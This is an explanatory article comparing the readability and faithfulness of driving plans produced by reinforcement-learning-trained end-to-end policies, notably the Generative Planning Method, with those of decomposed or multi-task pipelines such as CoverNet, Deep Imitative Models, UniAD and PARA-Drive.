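# Readable plans in end-to-end driving trained by reinforcement learning, compared with decomposed pipelines

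## What is a driving plan, and how does a car learn to make one?

A driving plan is a short sequence of positions for an automated car to pass through, targets to steer towards, or commands for the steering and pedals. Software produces the plan from sensor readings before the car acts, usually many times during one manoeuvre. Engineers build this software in two broad ways. In a decomposed pipeline, separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and pass their results to one another in fixed formats. In end-to-end driving, one neural network, trained as a whole, maps the sensor data to a plan or directly to controls. This learned mapping is called the policy.

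Most end-to-end policies learn by copying recorded driving, but some learn by trial and reward. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2022), in *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reported that a network trained purely by reward, without being shown a correct path, came to produce plans that people could interpret. Most of the background needed to judge that claim can be explained with an everyday example, in which a car comes up behind a slower one shortly before a junction where it has to turn right.

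### One right turn, two designs

In a decomposed pipeline, perception first turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects, in which the slower car is a box with a position and a size. Prediction then estimates where that box will be over the next few seconds. The car may go straight on, or turn right as well.

The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides planning into four layers: route planning, behaviour, motion planning and feedback control. Route planning determines where the car turns, and the behaviour layer determines whether it stays behind a slower car or passes it. Motion planning then works out a path the car can physically follow, with a position, heading and speed for each moment. Feedback control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects the car when it strays.

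If a car with a pipeline cuts the corner, an engineer can go back through the log and find the part at fault, such as a perception part that missed the kerb. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, count this as a major advantage of pipelines, but they also note that later parts lose any information left out of the format between two parts. If perception passes on only boxes, for example, the planner never receives the slower car's flashing indicator. Somebody has to foresee that indicators matter and add a field for them. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, already had around thirty such modules. If the planning part learns by copying, somebody also has to supply labelled examples of good plans, though researchers have trained such parts by reward as well.

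The end-to-end network receives the same images but does not have to produce boxes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define such systems as fully differentiable programs that take raw sensor data and output a plan, low-level controls or both. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every step of the calculation and adjust all the steps together. The layers pass along features, which are arrays of numbers with no assigned meaning. The flashing indicator can now influence the plan if that helped in training, but an engineer has no intermediate list in which to check whether it did.

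The contrast is less sharp in practice. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end networks also output detected objects or a map. These networks are still end-to-end because training couples those outputs to the final driving behaviour.

### Three outputs that all go by the name of plan

The most common form of driving plan is a row of points on the ground, called waypoints, spaced at equal intervals of time. The waypoints specify speed as well as direction. If they are half a second and two metres apart, the planned speed is four metres per second, and they get closer together as the car slows for a corner. A controller then converts the waypoints into commands. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), the target speed is the average distance between waypoints divided by the time between them, and the steering follows a circular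 arc fitted through them. Two PID controllers turn these targets into commands. A PID controller is a standard feedback rule that computes each correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing.

The controller determines which parts of the drawn line affect the driving. The one in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) steers towards a single waypoint about four metres ahead and sets its target speed from the average spacing of all the waypoints. It brakes if the target speed is below 0.4 metres per second or the car is going more than 1.1 times that speed. The shape of the far end of the plan therefore has no influence on the current steering.

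A setpoint is a target position given to a low-level controller, which the car need not reach. In Zhang and colleagues' driving system, the controller derives a direction and a speed from each setpoint, and a new setpoint replaces it 0.05 seconds later. To reach a setpoint ten metres ahead in that time, the car would have to travel at 200 metres per second. A row of setpoints drawn on a map therefore looks like a path, but the distance to each point indicates how fast the car should go, not where it will be.

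**Control commands.** A plan can also be a list of steering, throttle and brake values for the coming moments. To draw this plan, one must first compute where the commands would take the car, which depends on the vehicle because the same steering-wheel angle produces different curves in different vehicles. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) reports that a network predicting such sequences drove worse than one predicting only the next command. This is plausibly because, as the paper suggests, a controller that follows a path keeps correcting accumulated errors, while nothing corrects them when the car follows a fixed list of commands.

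Waypoints and direct control each have a weakness that matters in our scene. In *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) observed that policies that output a trajectory of waypoints and leave simple PID controllers to follow it can struggle in big turns, while policies that output only the current command tend to react late to obstacles. They combined both outputs in one network. Guan and colleagues now call trajectories the dominant interface in current research, partly because they are easier to inspect, but warn that the choice of controller can hide a policy's weaknesses.

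### Horizon and replanning

A plan's horizon is how far into the future it extends. Zhang and colleagues' driving plans covered one second, in 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. Current tests commonly use four seconds. At eight metres per second, a one-second plan reaches eight metres ahead, so it cannot include the right turn until the car is almost in the junction. A four-second plan includes the turn from 32 metres away.

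Cars seldom carry out a plan to its end. In the loop described by *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the policy predicts a series of waypoints, the controller extracts a sequence of commands and applies only the first, and the policy then plans again from the new situation. This process, called replanning, lets the car respond when the slower vehicle brakes. It also makes most of any drawn path a forecast that later plans may revise. Some methods keep an old plan until a new one looks clearly better.

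### Copying a driver

Both ways of training a policy use the same few terms. The state, *s*, is what the policy receives as input, which here is the camera image, the car's speed and the route ahead. The action, *a*, is what the policy outputs, which may be a single command, a setpoint or a whole plan. The policy is usually written π.

Imitation learning needs a collection of recorded situations, each with a plan label: a target path given as the right answer, usually the one a human driver took. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

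minimise (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)),

where oᵢ is one of N recorded observations, yᵢ is the expert's action or path, and L measures how far the policy's output lies from it. Training adjusts the network until the average discrepancy is small.

If the recorded driver stayed behind the slower car and then turned, training penalizes a policy that plans a safe pass, because the label contains only what that one driver did. If half of the drivers passed and half waited, a network that outputs a single path can learn the average of the two, which clips the slower car's rear corner.

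A second difficulty is called distribution shift. Human drivers mostly keep to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car returning to it. If a policy lets the car drift half a metre towards the kerb, the car is in a position that was rare in training, so the policy is likely to err again and let the car drift further.

### Collecting reward

Reinforcement learning does not use the recorded answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* that the method works by trial and error and needs a well-defined reward function, but no human label on each sample. A reward is a number that the training program computes after each step. In driving, the program typically adds to the reward for progress along the route and subtracts from it for crashes or driving on the pavement.

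Because the consequences of pulling out arrive seconds later, the next reward alone is a poor guide. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to be expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. (The version that Zhang and colleagues use adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.)

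Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car earns one point per metre and loses 20 for a crash. It makes one decision per second, γ = 0.9, and only three seconds count. Staying behind the slower car at four metres a second is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84, while a clean pass at seven metres a second is worth 18.97. If there is a probability p that the car crashes in the third second instead of travelling seven more metres, the value of passing falls by 21.87 × p. Passing is then worth less than waiting only when p exceeds about 37 per cent. A policy trained well on this reward would therefore overtake just before a junction at crash risks no sensible driver would accept. Chen and colleagues mention that critics have blamed simple reward functions of this sort for encouraging risky driving.

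The learning system is not given the crash probability, so it has to try actions and keep track of what follows. Many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q for a given state and action. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. If pulling out has often ended badly in similar scenes, the critic's estimate for it falls and the policy moves towards waiting, even though no one supplied an example path in which the car waits.

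Learning by trial and error includes crashing, so researchers mostly do it in simulation. CARLA, the simulator that comes up most often, is an open-source program that renders towns with other cars and pedestrians and lets a policy drive a virtual car through them.

End-to-end driving systems trained by reinforcement learning performed poorly for a long time. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no published system of this kind had matched imitation learning. Guan and colleagues write that imitation is still the dominant source of training signal, and Yang and colleagues describe a recipe that starts with imitation and then uses reward to refine the result. A policy that learned its plans from reward alone is therefore fairly unusual.

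### Testing a plan and testing a drive

In an open-loop test, the policy plans for recorded scenes, and its plans don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, its actions move the car, which changes what it sees next. Open-loop tests usually score how closely a plan matches what the human driver did, which can penalize reward-trained policies for driving safely in ways the human did not. Closed-loop tests mostly run in simulators. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the usual choice is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each with one difficult situation.

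The two kinds of test can give very different results. Tampuu and colleagues describe a comparison of 45 driving models in which squared error against recorded driving correlated only weakly, at 0.39, with success in closed loop. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on turns. When the models' four-second plans were scored one at a time on recorded scenes, they succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of turns. When the same models drove by themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

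Small heading errors inside the junction explain many of the failed turns. Gao and colleagues took 71 turns that models had failed and rotated each plan by the car's heading error at that moment before it reached the controller. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees in one simulator and 1.8 in another. These corrections rescued 36 of the 71 turns, while rotating by the same angles in random directions rescued three. At ten metres ahead, 1.8 degrees shifts a line sideways by only about 30 centimetres, so the drawn plan would still look like a sensible right turn.

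### Readable and faithful

People who call a driving system interpretable may mean that its plans are readable, so that a person can tell from a plan what the car is about to do. They may instead mean that a display or explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually caused the policy's output. Zhang and colleagues present their plans as a way to communicate the algorithm's "intent", which in everyday use covers both what someone is going to do and why.

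A plan that bends right, with its points close together, is readable if the car then makes a slow right turn. One could check this by showing people the plan, asking them what the car will do next and comparing their answers with the drive. The plan does not show why the car slows. If there is a slower vehicle in front, most viewers would say the car is slowing because of it, but a network that slows before every right turn, with or without traffic, would produce the same plan. One would have to remove the slower vehicle and see whether the plan changes to tell which explanation is right.

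Tampuu and colleagues write that one can visualise commands or predicted routes, but "how the system reached these outputs is often not clear". Elsewhere in the survey, they suggest that waypoints help to pinpoint the reason for a questionable decision. That seems right for the other kind of output they discuss there, named quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, which a hand-written controller then uses. If the car brakes late because that distance was wrong, an engineer can see the error in the log. Logged waypoints are much less informative. An engineer can use them to tell whether the fault lay in the path or in the controller that followed it, but not what inside the network caused a faulty path.

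## How do decomposed pipelines get readable plans, and what labels do they need?

Zhang and colleagues reported that their driving plans emerged from reward alone. They said decomposed methods, by contrast, need "additional labels as direct supervision", and cited CoverNet and Deep Imitative Models as examples. The contrast is partly fair, but labels in driving include both annotations that take people many hours to draw and recordings of where cars went.

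### What people draw and what the car records

In the earlier example, a car has to turn right behind a slower one. To create training data for the perception part, annotators draw a three-dimensional box around the slower car at regular intervals in a recording and give it the same identity each time, so that the boxes form a track. Many pipelines also use a high-definition map of the lanes, crossings and drivable area, which somebody has to make.

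The prediction part has to learn where the slower car will go, and its label is where the car actually went. A program can read this off the later part of the track, so prediction needs no annotation beyond the track itself. The planning part usually learns from the path of the recording car. That car logs its own position while the human drives, so this label needs no annotator.

The public nuScenes dataset illustrates the scale of the hand labeling. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) describes it as 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with tracks annotated by hand twice per second. That is only about five and a half hours of driving, but annotators had to draw boxes around objects at roughly 40,000 moments. *CoverNet* also uses 60 hours of in-house driving data from Singapore, for which detection and tracking software produced the tracks automatically.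 These tracks yielded around 11 million usable examples of a moving vehicle, compared with just under 50,000 from nuScenes.

### CoverNet: choosing from a list of paths

CoverNet predicts the movement of other vehicles, such as the slower car in our scene. It takes as input a drawing of the scene from above, rather than a camera image. A program makes this drawing from the map and the tracked boxes. The drawing covers 40 metres ahead of the vehicle being predicted, 10 metres behind it and 25 metres to each side, and shows recent positions as faded boxes. The network also receives that vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turning.

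In its simplest version, CoverNet chooses from a trajectory vocabulary, a fixed list of candidate paths. To make the list, Phan-Minh and colleagues started with 20,000 recorded paths. A program repeatedly picked the path that lay close to the most paths not yet covered. With fewer than 2,000 picks, the list came within two metres of the recorded paths at every moment over six seconds. Other versions generate some or all of the candidates from a simple model of how a vehicle moves at its current speed, which rules out physically impossible turns.

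The network gives each candidate k a score fₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

During training, a program picks the candidate path that is closest, on average, to the one the vehicle actually took, and the network learns to give that candidate a higher probability. If half of all drivers go straight and half turn right, the network can give each option a probability of about one half, whereas a network that outputs a single path can produce a poor average of the two.

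Phan-Minh and colleagues counted a prediction as a hit if one of the five most probable candidate paths stayed within two metres of the true path for all six seconds. On nuScenes, CoverNet's hit rate was 33 per cent, against 13 per cent for the best rival. On the larger Singapore dataset, it was 57 per cent against 30. Networks that output coordinates directly did better when only the most probable path counted. On nuScenes, extending the list beyond about 500 to 1,000 candidates did not help further, which Phan-Minh and colleagues suspect is because the dataset is small.

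CoverNet is an odd example of a method that needs labelled plans, because it predicts other drivers' paths rather than planning. Phan-Minh and colleagues write that they cannot plan directly over the candidate paths because they do not know the other drivers' goals or preferences. CoverNet still supports the broader point about labels, because it depends on tracked boxes and a high-definition map. Its predictions are also readable, but fairly trivially, because the network can only choose from a fixed list of paths that its designers could have looked through beforehand.

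### Deep Imitative Models: imitation with a destination

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, plan the car's own path. The expert they imitated was the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot. They let it drive for about 25 hours among 100 other vehicles and recorded the vehicles' paths along with the autopilot's laser measurements. The simulator supplied the state of the traffic lights, and nobody drew boxes by hand for this dataset.

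From these recordings, the network learns a probability density q(s | φ), where s is a path of 40 positions over four seconds and φ stands for the observations. The density is high for paths the autopilot would be likely to take in that situation. The network computes the density one position at a time, each time starting from where the car would be if it kept its current velocity, then adding a learned correction and a learned amount of spread.

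To get anywhere in particular, the system also needs a goal, G, which an ordinary route planner supplies as points along the road. The system then looks for the path s* with the highest total of two scores:

s* = argmax [log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ)]

The first score measures how typical the path is of the expert, and the second measures how well it reaches the goal. The search begins with a random path and adjusts it in small steps that raise the total score.

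Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is just around a right-hand corner and the second score is −d²/8, where d is the distance in metres from the end of the path to the goal. Driving straight on is very typical of the autopilot, so its first score is 103, but it ends eight metres from the goal, for a total of 95. A proper right turn has a first score of 102 and ends one metre from the goal, for a total of about 101.9. A shortcut over the pavement ends exactly at the goal, but its total is only 80 because the autopilot does not drive there. The system picks the right turn because it has the highest total.

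Rhinehart and colleagues call these plans interpretable because one can draw them on the ground plane. Their experiments measured how well the car drove, not whether people could read the plans. Both of the systems that Zhang and colleagues contrast produce a short path that people can look at, but they differ in how the network learned to produce it.

"Decomposed" is a loose description here, because the network turns laser measurements into a path without first listing objects. The separate parts are the route planner and a PID controller, and Zhang and colleagues' system also has a low-level controller.

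The two still differ substantially, because Rhinehart and colleagues' network learned from paths given as right answers and GPM did not. But collecting those paths took driving time, not annotation. The paths also let the network learn from a fixed set of recordings, without trial and error.

### Labels inside an end-to-end network

Some end-to-end networks keep the labelled tasks of a pipeline but train them together. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called UniAD. It converts images from several cameras into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. Separate modules then track other road users, draw a map, forecast those users' paths and predict which patches of ground will be occupied. Each module has its own labels, but passes on features instead of finished bounding boxes.

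The planner combines the features that represent the car itself with a command such as "turn right", also uses the overhead grid directly, and outputs waypoints. The label for these waypoints is the human driver's recorded path. A hand-written correction step then moves the waypoints away from areas that the network predicts will be occupied.

In such a chain, a car's recorded path may not start where the network places the car. If the network places the slower car half a metre too far to the left, joining that position to the recorded path creates an impossible swerve. Hu and colleagues therefore smoothed the target paths during training, which lowered the forecasting error by 5 per cent.

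The extra tasks seem to improve the plan. When Hu and colleagues trained the planner without them, its waypoints lay 1.13 metres from the human driver's path on average, and 0.77 per cent of plans collided with another road user in the recording. With all the tasks, the figures were 1.00 metres and 0.43 per cent.

A viewer can compare UniAD's plan with boxes, a map and forecasts from the same network, but the plan can disagree with them. Hu and colleagues report cases in which the plan stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed an object. Their slides, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, show that the planner can still use features from the missed object's location. This is useful on the road, but it means the displayed boxes can omit objects that influenced the plan.

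*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) tested how much UniAD's planner needs the other modules by removing connections between them. It first removed two that hurt performance more than they helped. When it also removed the link from the forecasting module to the planner, the collision rate rose from 0.13 to 0.20 per cent and the average distance from the human path rose from 0.53 to 0.57 metres. The planner had made some use of the link, but most of the information it needed was already in the overhead grid.

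Their final system has no links between the modules. The planner receives only the grid, the route command and, optionally, data about the car's own motion. It still works when the map, forecasting and occupancy modules are switched off while the car drives. With them off, the system ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

PARA-Drive therefore predicts boxes and maps alongside the plan, and its planner does not use them. A wrong box cannot cause a wrong plan, although faulty features in the grid may cause both.

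Leaving a task out of training, by contrast, made the plans worse. Without the occupancy task, the collision rate of a planner that used only the grid rose from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent, and without the forecasting task it rose to 0.60 per cent. Leaving out the map task made little difference to collisions, but the rate at which waypoints fell outside the human driver's lane rose from 1.2 to 3.0 per cent. So the annotators' labels do affect the plan, through the features that all the tasks share.

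These are all open-loop results on nuScenes. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop. *DriveTransformer* (2025) raises the same objection to PARA-Drive, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of closed-loop testing as a limitation. PARA-Drive's planner still works without the boxes, since that follows from its design. But open-loop scores predict closed-loop success only weakly, so the evidence that the extra tasks improve driving is weaker.

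### What an interface allows, and what it costs

Defined interfaces are useful partly because a team can test a part by itself. Phan-Minh and colleagues could score CoverNet against recorded paths without driving a car. But such tests can overstate how well a part will work on the road. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), the UniAD paper, notes in its supplement that most forecasting datasets supply ground-truth boxes, which a car on the road does not have.

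Interfaces also help engineers locate faults. If an engineer suspects that the tracker missed the slower car, they can insert the missing box by hand and run the planner again. If the new plan leaves room for the car, the missing box was probably the problem. The same edit would change nothing in PARA-Drive, because its planner does not receive the boxes. The result would be harder to interpret in UniAD, because its planner receives both the tracker's features and the grid.

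A plan that passes through an interface can also be changed or rejected before the car acts on it. Rhinehart and colleagues tried several versions of this without retraining their network:

- They added a rule that removed goals more than five metres away at a red light and goals closer than five metres at a green one. In the town used for training, with other traffic present, red-light violations fell from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent.
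- They gave the planner a map of simulated potholes. In the same town, the car hit 10 of 230, compared with 177 without the map. In a second town, it hit 35 of 154, compared with 82. The car sometimes entered the opposite lane to avoid them, and it completed nine and seven of its ten runs in the two towns, where it had completed all ten before.
- They used the planner's total score to flag unreliable plans. It flagged 97.5 per cent of plans towards points off the road, and about 11 per cent of plans towards places where the expert had really gone.

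Zhang and colleagues suggest that later parts of a driving system could adjust GPM's plans too. This seems possible, but setpoints do not mark where the car will be, so a pothole check would first have to predict how the controller and the car respond to them.

Overriding a plan doesn't always make it safer. Hu and colleagues found that UniAD's correction step reduced the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent. But Weng and colleagues found that removing the step cut the average collision rate from 0.40 to 0.16 per cent, and they report that the step often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. The disagreement may come partly from the scoring. The older scoring method ignored the direction the car was facing and divided the ground into half-metre squares, so even the human drivers' recorded paths counted as collisions 0.38 per cent of the time. Weng and colleagues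 corrected both problems before running their comparison.

The main drawback of an interface is that it loses information, such as the flashing indicator that boxes leave out. Confidence cut-offs discard more. If the pipeline passes on only detections above 50 per cent, the planner does not receive a pedestrian by the kerb detected at 45 per cent. Guan and colleagues add that the parts may have poorly matched aims. Perception teams optimize detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and a prediction part may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well.

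Weng and colleagues measured something close to this disadvantage by disconnecting the planner from the overhead grid and giving it either a module's finished, human-readable output or that module's internal features.

| What the planner received besides the route command | Collisions | Average distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
| Boxes from the forecasting module | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
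| Internal features of the forecasting module | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Finished map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Internal features of the map module | 0.20% | 0.58 m |

The readable outputs led to about six or seven times as many collisions as the internal features. The gap would probably be smaller in a real pipeline, which would give the planner boxes and a map together. Still, the result suggests why researchers have been willing to give up interfaces that people can inspect.

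Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most industrial systems still used standalone models for separate tasks. Research has since moved largely to the middle ground, where Guan and colleagues place many influential systems in their August 2026 survey. *UniTeD* (2026), for example, produces perception and planning outputs through one shared process, and reports a driving score of 87.3, the highest in its comparison. Other systems use no perception labels. Guan and colleagues mention one, World4Drive, that plans from a learned internal model of the scene. Their survey excludes proprietary systems that disclosed too little technical detail, so it is a better guide to research than to the systems companies now put on the road.

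## How can an agent learn multi-step plans from reward alone?

Zhang and colleagues designed the Generative Planning Method (GPM) mainly to help a reinforcement learning system explore, rather than to produce readable plans. Their abstract mentions easier interpretation last, after two benefits for exploration.

### Why noise on single actions explores badly

A policy can learn that passing a slower car earns more reward only after the car has passed one, at least by chance. Many algorithms create such chances by adding random noise to every action. One of them is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which GPM builds on. SAC's policy outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the system draws each action at random from that curve.

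Passing takes sustained movement, which this kind of noise rarely produces. If a car takes 20 actions per second and the noise pushes it left or right with equal probability each time, the chance that it pushes left for a whole second is about one in a million. Usually the pushes cancel out and the car wobbles behind the slower one. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) showed the same effect on an open grid, where the agent started at the top centre. Even when every move was random, the agent took a very long time to reach the bottom corners.

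One approach is to pick a random action and repeat it for a random number of steps. *TempoRL* (2021) describes a method that learns how long to repeat each action. In one grid test, an agent with random durations needed about twice as many steps to reach the goal as one with learned durations.

Action repeat is rigid because it applies the same action for several steps. A car passing another has to go left, then straight, then right. If it keeps steering left, it ends up on the far pavement. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the persistence of action repeat while letting the actions in a sequence differ.

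### The plan generator

GPM's policy is called the plan generator. It takes the current state *s* and outputs a plan τ of L actions. It produces the first action in the same way as SAC:

a₁ = μ(s) + σ(s) × n

Here μ(s) is the centre of the bell curve, σ(s) is its width and n is a random number. A recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one step to the next, then produces the other actions one at a time:

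aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + g(hᵢ₊₁, aᵢ)

The term g is a learned correction. If g is close to zero at the start of training, each plan simply repeats its first action, so GPM starts out as a form of action repeat. Training then changes g, and the plans begin to bend. (In the driving version, the plans start out as straight lines instead.)

Only the first step is random, so two plans that start from the same state with the same first action are identical. This keeps each plan coherent, but the generator cannot produce two plans that start the same way, going straight for half a second, and then differ, with one passing the slower car and the other staying behind it. CoverNet, which chooses from a list of whole paths, can give a high probability to both.

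### Scoring every part of a plan

SAC's critic estimates the value of one action. GPM's critic reads the plan one action at a time and outputs a value after each. It therefore scores every prefix, meaning the first action, the first two actions, and so on up to the full plan. If τₗ stands for the first l actions, the value of that prefix is

Q(s, τₗ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡQ(s′, τ′)]

The car carries out the l actions and collects the rewards r₁ to rₗ. It then arrives in a new state s′, where the policy generates a new plan τ′.

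Training alternates between two objectives. The critic learns to make its estimate match the rewards that followed in past experience, plus its own estimate for what comes later:

minimise E[(Q(s, τₗ) − T)²], where T = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡQ̄(s′, τ′)

Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the target stable. The generator learns to produce plans that the critic scores highly:

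maximise E[Q(s, τₗ)], where τ comes from the plan generator

In both cases, the training program picks the length l at random between 1 and L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-step plan hits the kerb at its third step. The first two prefixes may each be worth 10, because the policy makes a new plan afterwards and can still avoid the kerb. The full plan is worth −10 because it includes the collision. Since the critic is differentiable, the training program can calculate how that value would change if the third action pointed slightly further left, and it adjusts the generator accordingly without being given a correct third action.

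Later steps get less of this training. In a 20-step plan, every prefix contains the first action, half contain the eleventh, and one in twenty contains the last. The end of a plan is therefore probably less refined than the beginning.

### What the critic learns from

The training data come from a replay buffer, a store of past states, executed actions and rewards. The training program picks a random moment in the buffer and treats the next l executed actions as one plan. They may have come from one plan or several, because the agent may have switched plans partway through. Treating them as a single plan lets GPM reuse all of its experience.

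Q is defined to score a plan as if the car carried it out without revision, but the car that produced the data could revise its plans. Suppose the slower car ahead brakes suddenly half of the time, and the policy then switches to a plan that brakes too. The buffer will contain the sequence "keep going, keep going, keep going" only from the times when the other car did not brake. The critic will learn that this sequence is safe, although a car that carried it out without revision would crash half of the time.

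Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, analysed this problem for critics that score action sequences. They call a dataset open-loop consistent if replaying the recorded actions blindly leads to nearly the same states as in the recordings. If that holds for every recorded sequence, and the data also cover the best behaviour, the learned policy is close to the best possible one. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With γ = 0.99 and 20-step sequences, a 1 per cent mismatch allows a worst-case loss of about a sixth of the maximum possible return. If the condition holds only on average, the critic can score lucky successes as if they were reliable, and so rank very poor sequences above better ones.

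GPM's critic learns from the same kind of data, so it should have the same weakness. GPM's plans may be too optimistic about what other road users will do. This probably affects the car's driving less than it affects the plan shown to a viewer, because the car can switch plans when something goes wrong, while the viewer sees the whole optimistic plan.

### When to keep a plan and when to replace it

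The generator produces a new plan at every step. GPM also takes the plan it was following, removes the action it has just carried out and shifts the rest forward. In driving, it recalculates the remaining setpoints relative to the car's new position. GPM then chooses between the old plan and the new one.

The old plan is always shorter, so the critic compares the two only over the length that the old one has left. If 15 steps remain, it scores those against the first 15 steps of the new plan. Let Δ be the value of the new plan minus the value of the old one. During training, the system switches with probability

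P(switch) = exp(Δ) / (exp(ε) + exp(Δ))

The threshold ε, which cannot be negative, biases the choice towards the old plan. When ε is 1, the chance of switching is 27 per cent if the two plans are equally good, 50 per cent if the new plan is better by 1, and 88 per cent if it is better by 3. The system still switches 5 per cent of the time when the new plan is worse by 2. In a task that gives one point per metre travelled, a gain of 1 means one extra metre.

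GPM adjusts ε automatically so that the agent keeps each plan for a target number of steps on average. Zhang and colleagues set this target to half the plan's length, which is 10 of 20 steps in driving. If the agent has been switching too often, ε rises. As a rough estimate, if new plans are usually no better than old ones, the agent must have about an 8 per cent chance of switching at each step to average 10 steps per plan, which requires an ε of about 2.4.

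After training, the system stops choosing randomly. The generator uses the centre of the bell curve as the first action, and the system switches plans exactly when the gain exceeds ε. With an ε of 1, it would always keep the old plan at a gain of 0 and replace it at a gain of 3.

### Comparison with model-predictive control and action repeat

Model-predictive control (MPC), an older way of using plans, uses a model to predict how the vehicle will move and searches for the action sequence that scores best on a set objective. The vehicle carries out only the first action before the search starts again. GPM needs no such model and doesn't search while driving, because its generator has already been trained to output high-value plans.

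The two methods also differ in how long they keep a plan. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of GPM that replaced its plan at every step, as MPC does, and report that it was less suitable for exploration. This makes sense because every new plan starts with fresh noise, so an agent that carries out only the first action of each plan moves about as jitterily as one using SAC. This argument applies only to training, because keeping a plan no longer helps the agent explore once the noise is off.

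Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the later steps of a plan are any good. They made the agent carry out each plan to the end without using new observations, and compared this with repeating one action for the same number of steps. Repeating one action worked for swinging up a pole on a cart. For landing a spacecraft, repetition performed much worse as the number of steps grew, while GPM's performance stayed stable over a wide range of plan lengths.

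This is good evidence that a network can learn useful later steps from reward, since the agent had to rely on them. But in this version the agent also trained by carrying out its plans in full, which made its data much closer to open-loop consistent. The later steps may be worse in the standard version, which often discards them. The discarded steps never enter the replay buffer, and the critic can estimate their value only from similar sequences that the agent did carry out.

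In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested GPM against seven other methods on 12 control tasks. GPM learned faster on some tasks and finished level with or ahead of the other methods. But the plans had only three steps in all but two tasks. They had ten steps in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and the other exception was the driving task.

They also found that plan length made little difference to performance. But in that test the agent's target was to keep each plan for only 1.5 steps on average, so it would rarely have reached the end of a longer one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether long plans are accurate.

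### Which part of the plan causes the driving?

Suppose GPM draws a plan of 20 setpoints, follows it for ten steps and then switches to another plan. Only the first ten setpoints reached the controller. They caused the car's movement, so that part of the plan faithfully describes what drove the car.

Committing to a plan for several steps therefore makes more of the drawn line faithful in this sense. If the car replaced its plan at every step, only the first setpoint of each plan would affect the controller. A viewer cannot tell in advance where the faithful part ends, because that depends on plans the generator has not made yet. A log shows where the car replaced each plan, so an engineer could colour the line up to that point afterwards.

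The discarded part still influences the car indirectly, because the critic includes that part when comparing the old plan with a new one. If the last ten setpoints have a high estimated value, the car may keep the old plan longer. One could test this by changing only those setpoints and checking whether the car switches plans at a different moment.

Even the part that the car followed does not show why the network chose those setpoints.

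### Action chunking since 2025

The usual term now for a short sequence of actions that a policy outputs together is an "action chunk". Action chunking became popular in robots that learn by imitation. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) introduced Q-chunking, which applies the technique to reinforcement learning. The policy outputs a chunk, the robot carries it out without using new observations, and the critic scores the chunk as a whole.

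Chunks help the critic as well as exploration. If a reward arrives five steps after an action, an ordinary critic passes the reward information back one step per update, while a critic that scores five-step chunks can pass it back in a single update. GPM's critic has the same advantage.

On 25 simulated robot tasks, Q-chunking had an average success rate of 86 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the best earlier method tested. But the policy also learned from recorded data, and a constraint kept it close to the recorded behaviour. When Li, Zhou and Levine added chunks to the best earlier method without such a constraint, its success rate fell to 61 per cent. So the recordings supplied much of the coherent movement that GPM has to learn from reward.

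On one group of tasks, performance improved as chunks grew to ten actions and then fell, and the policy never succeeded with chunks of 50. With longer chunks, the policy may have been too slow to react, or the sequences may have been too hard to learn.

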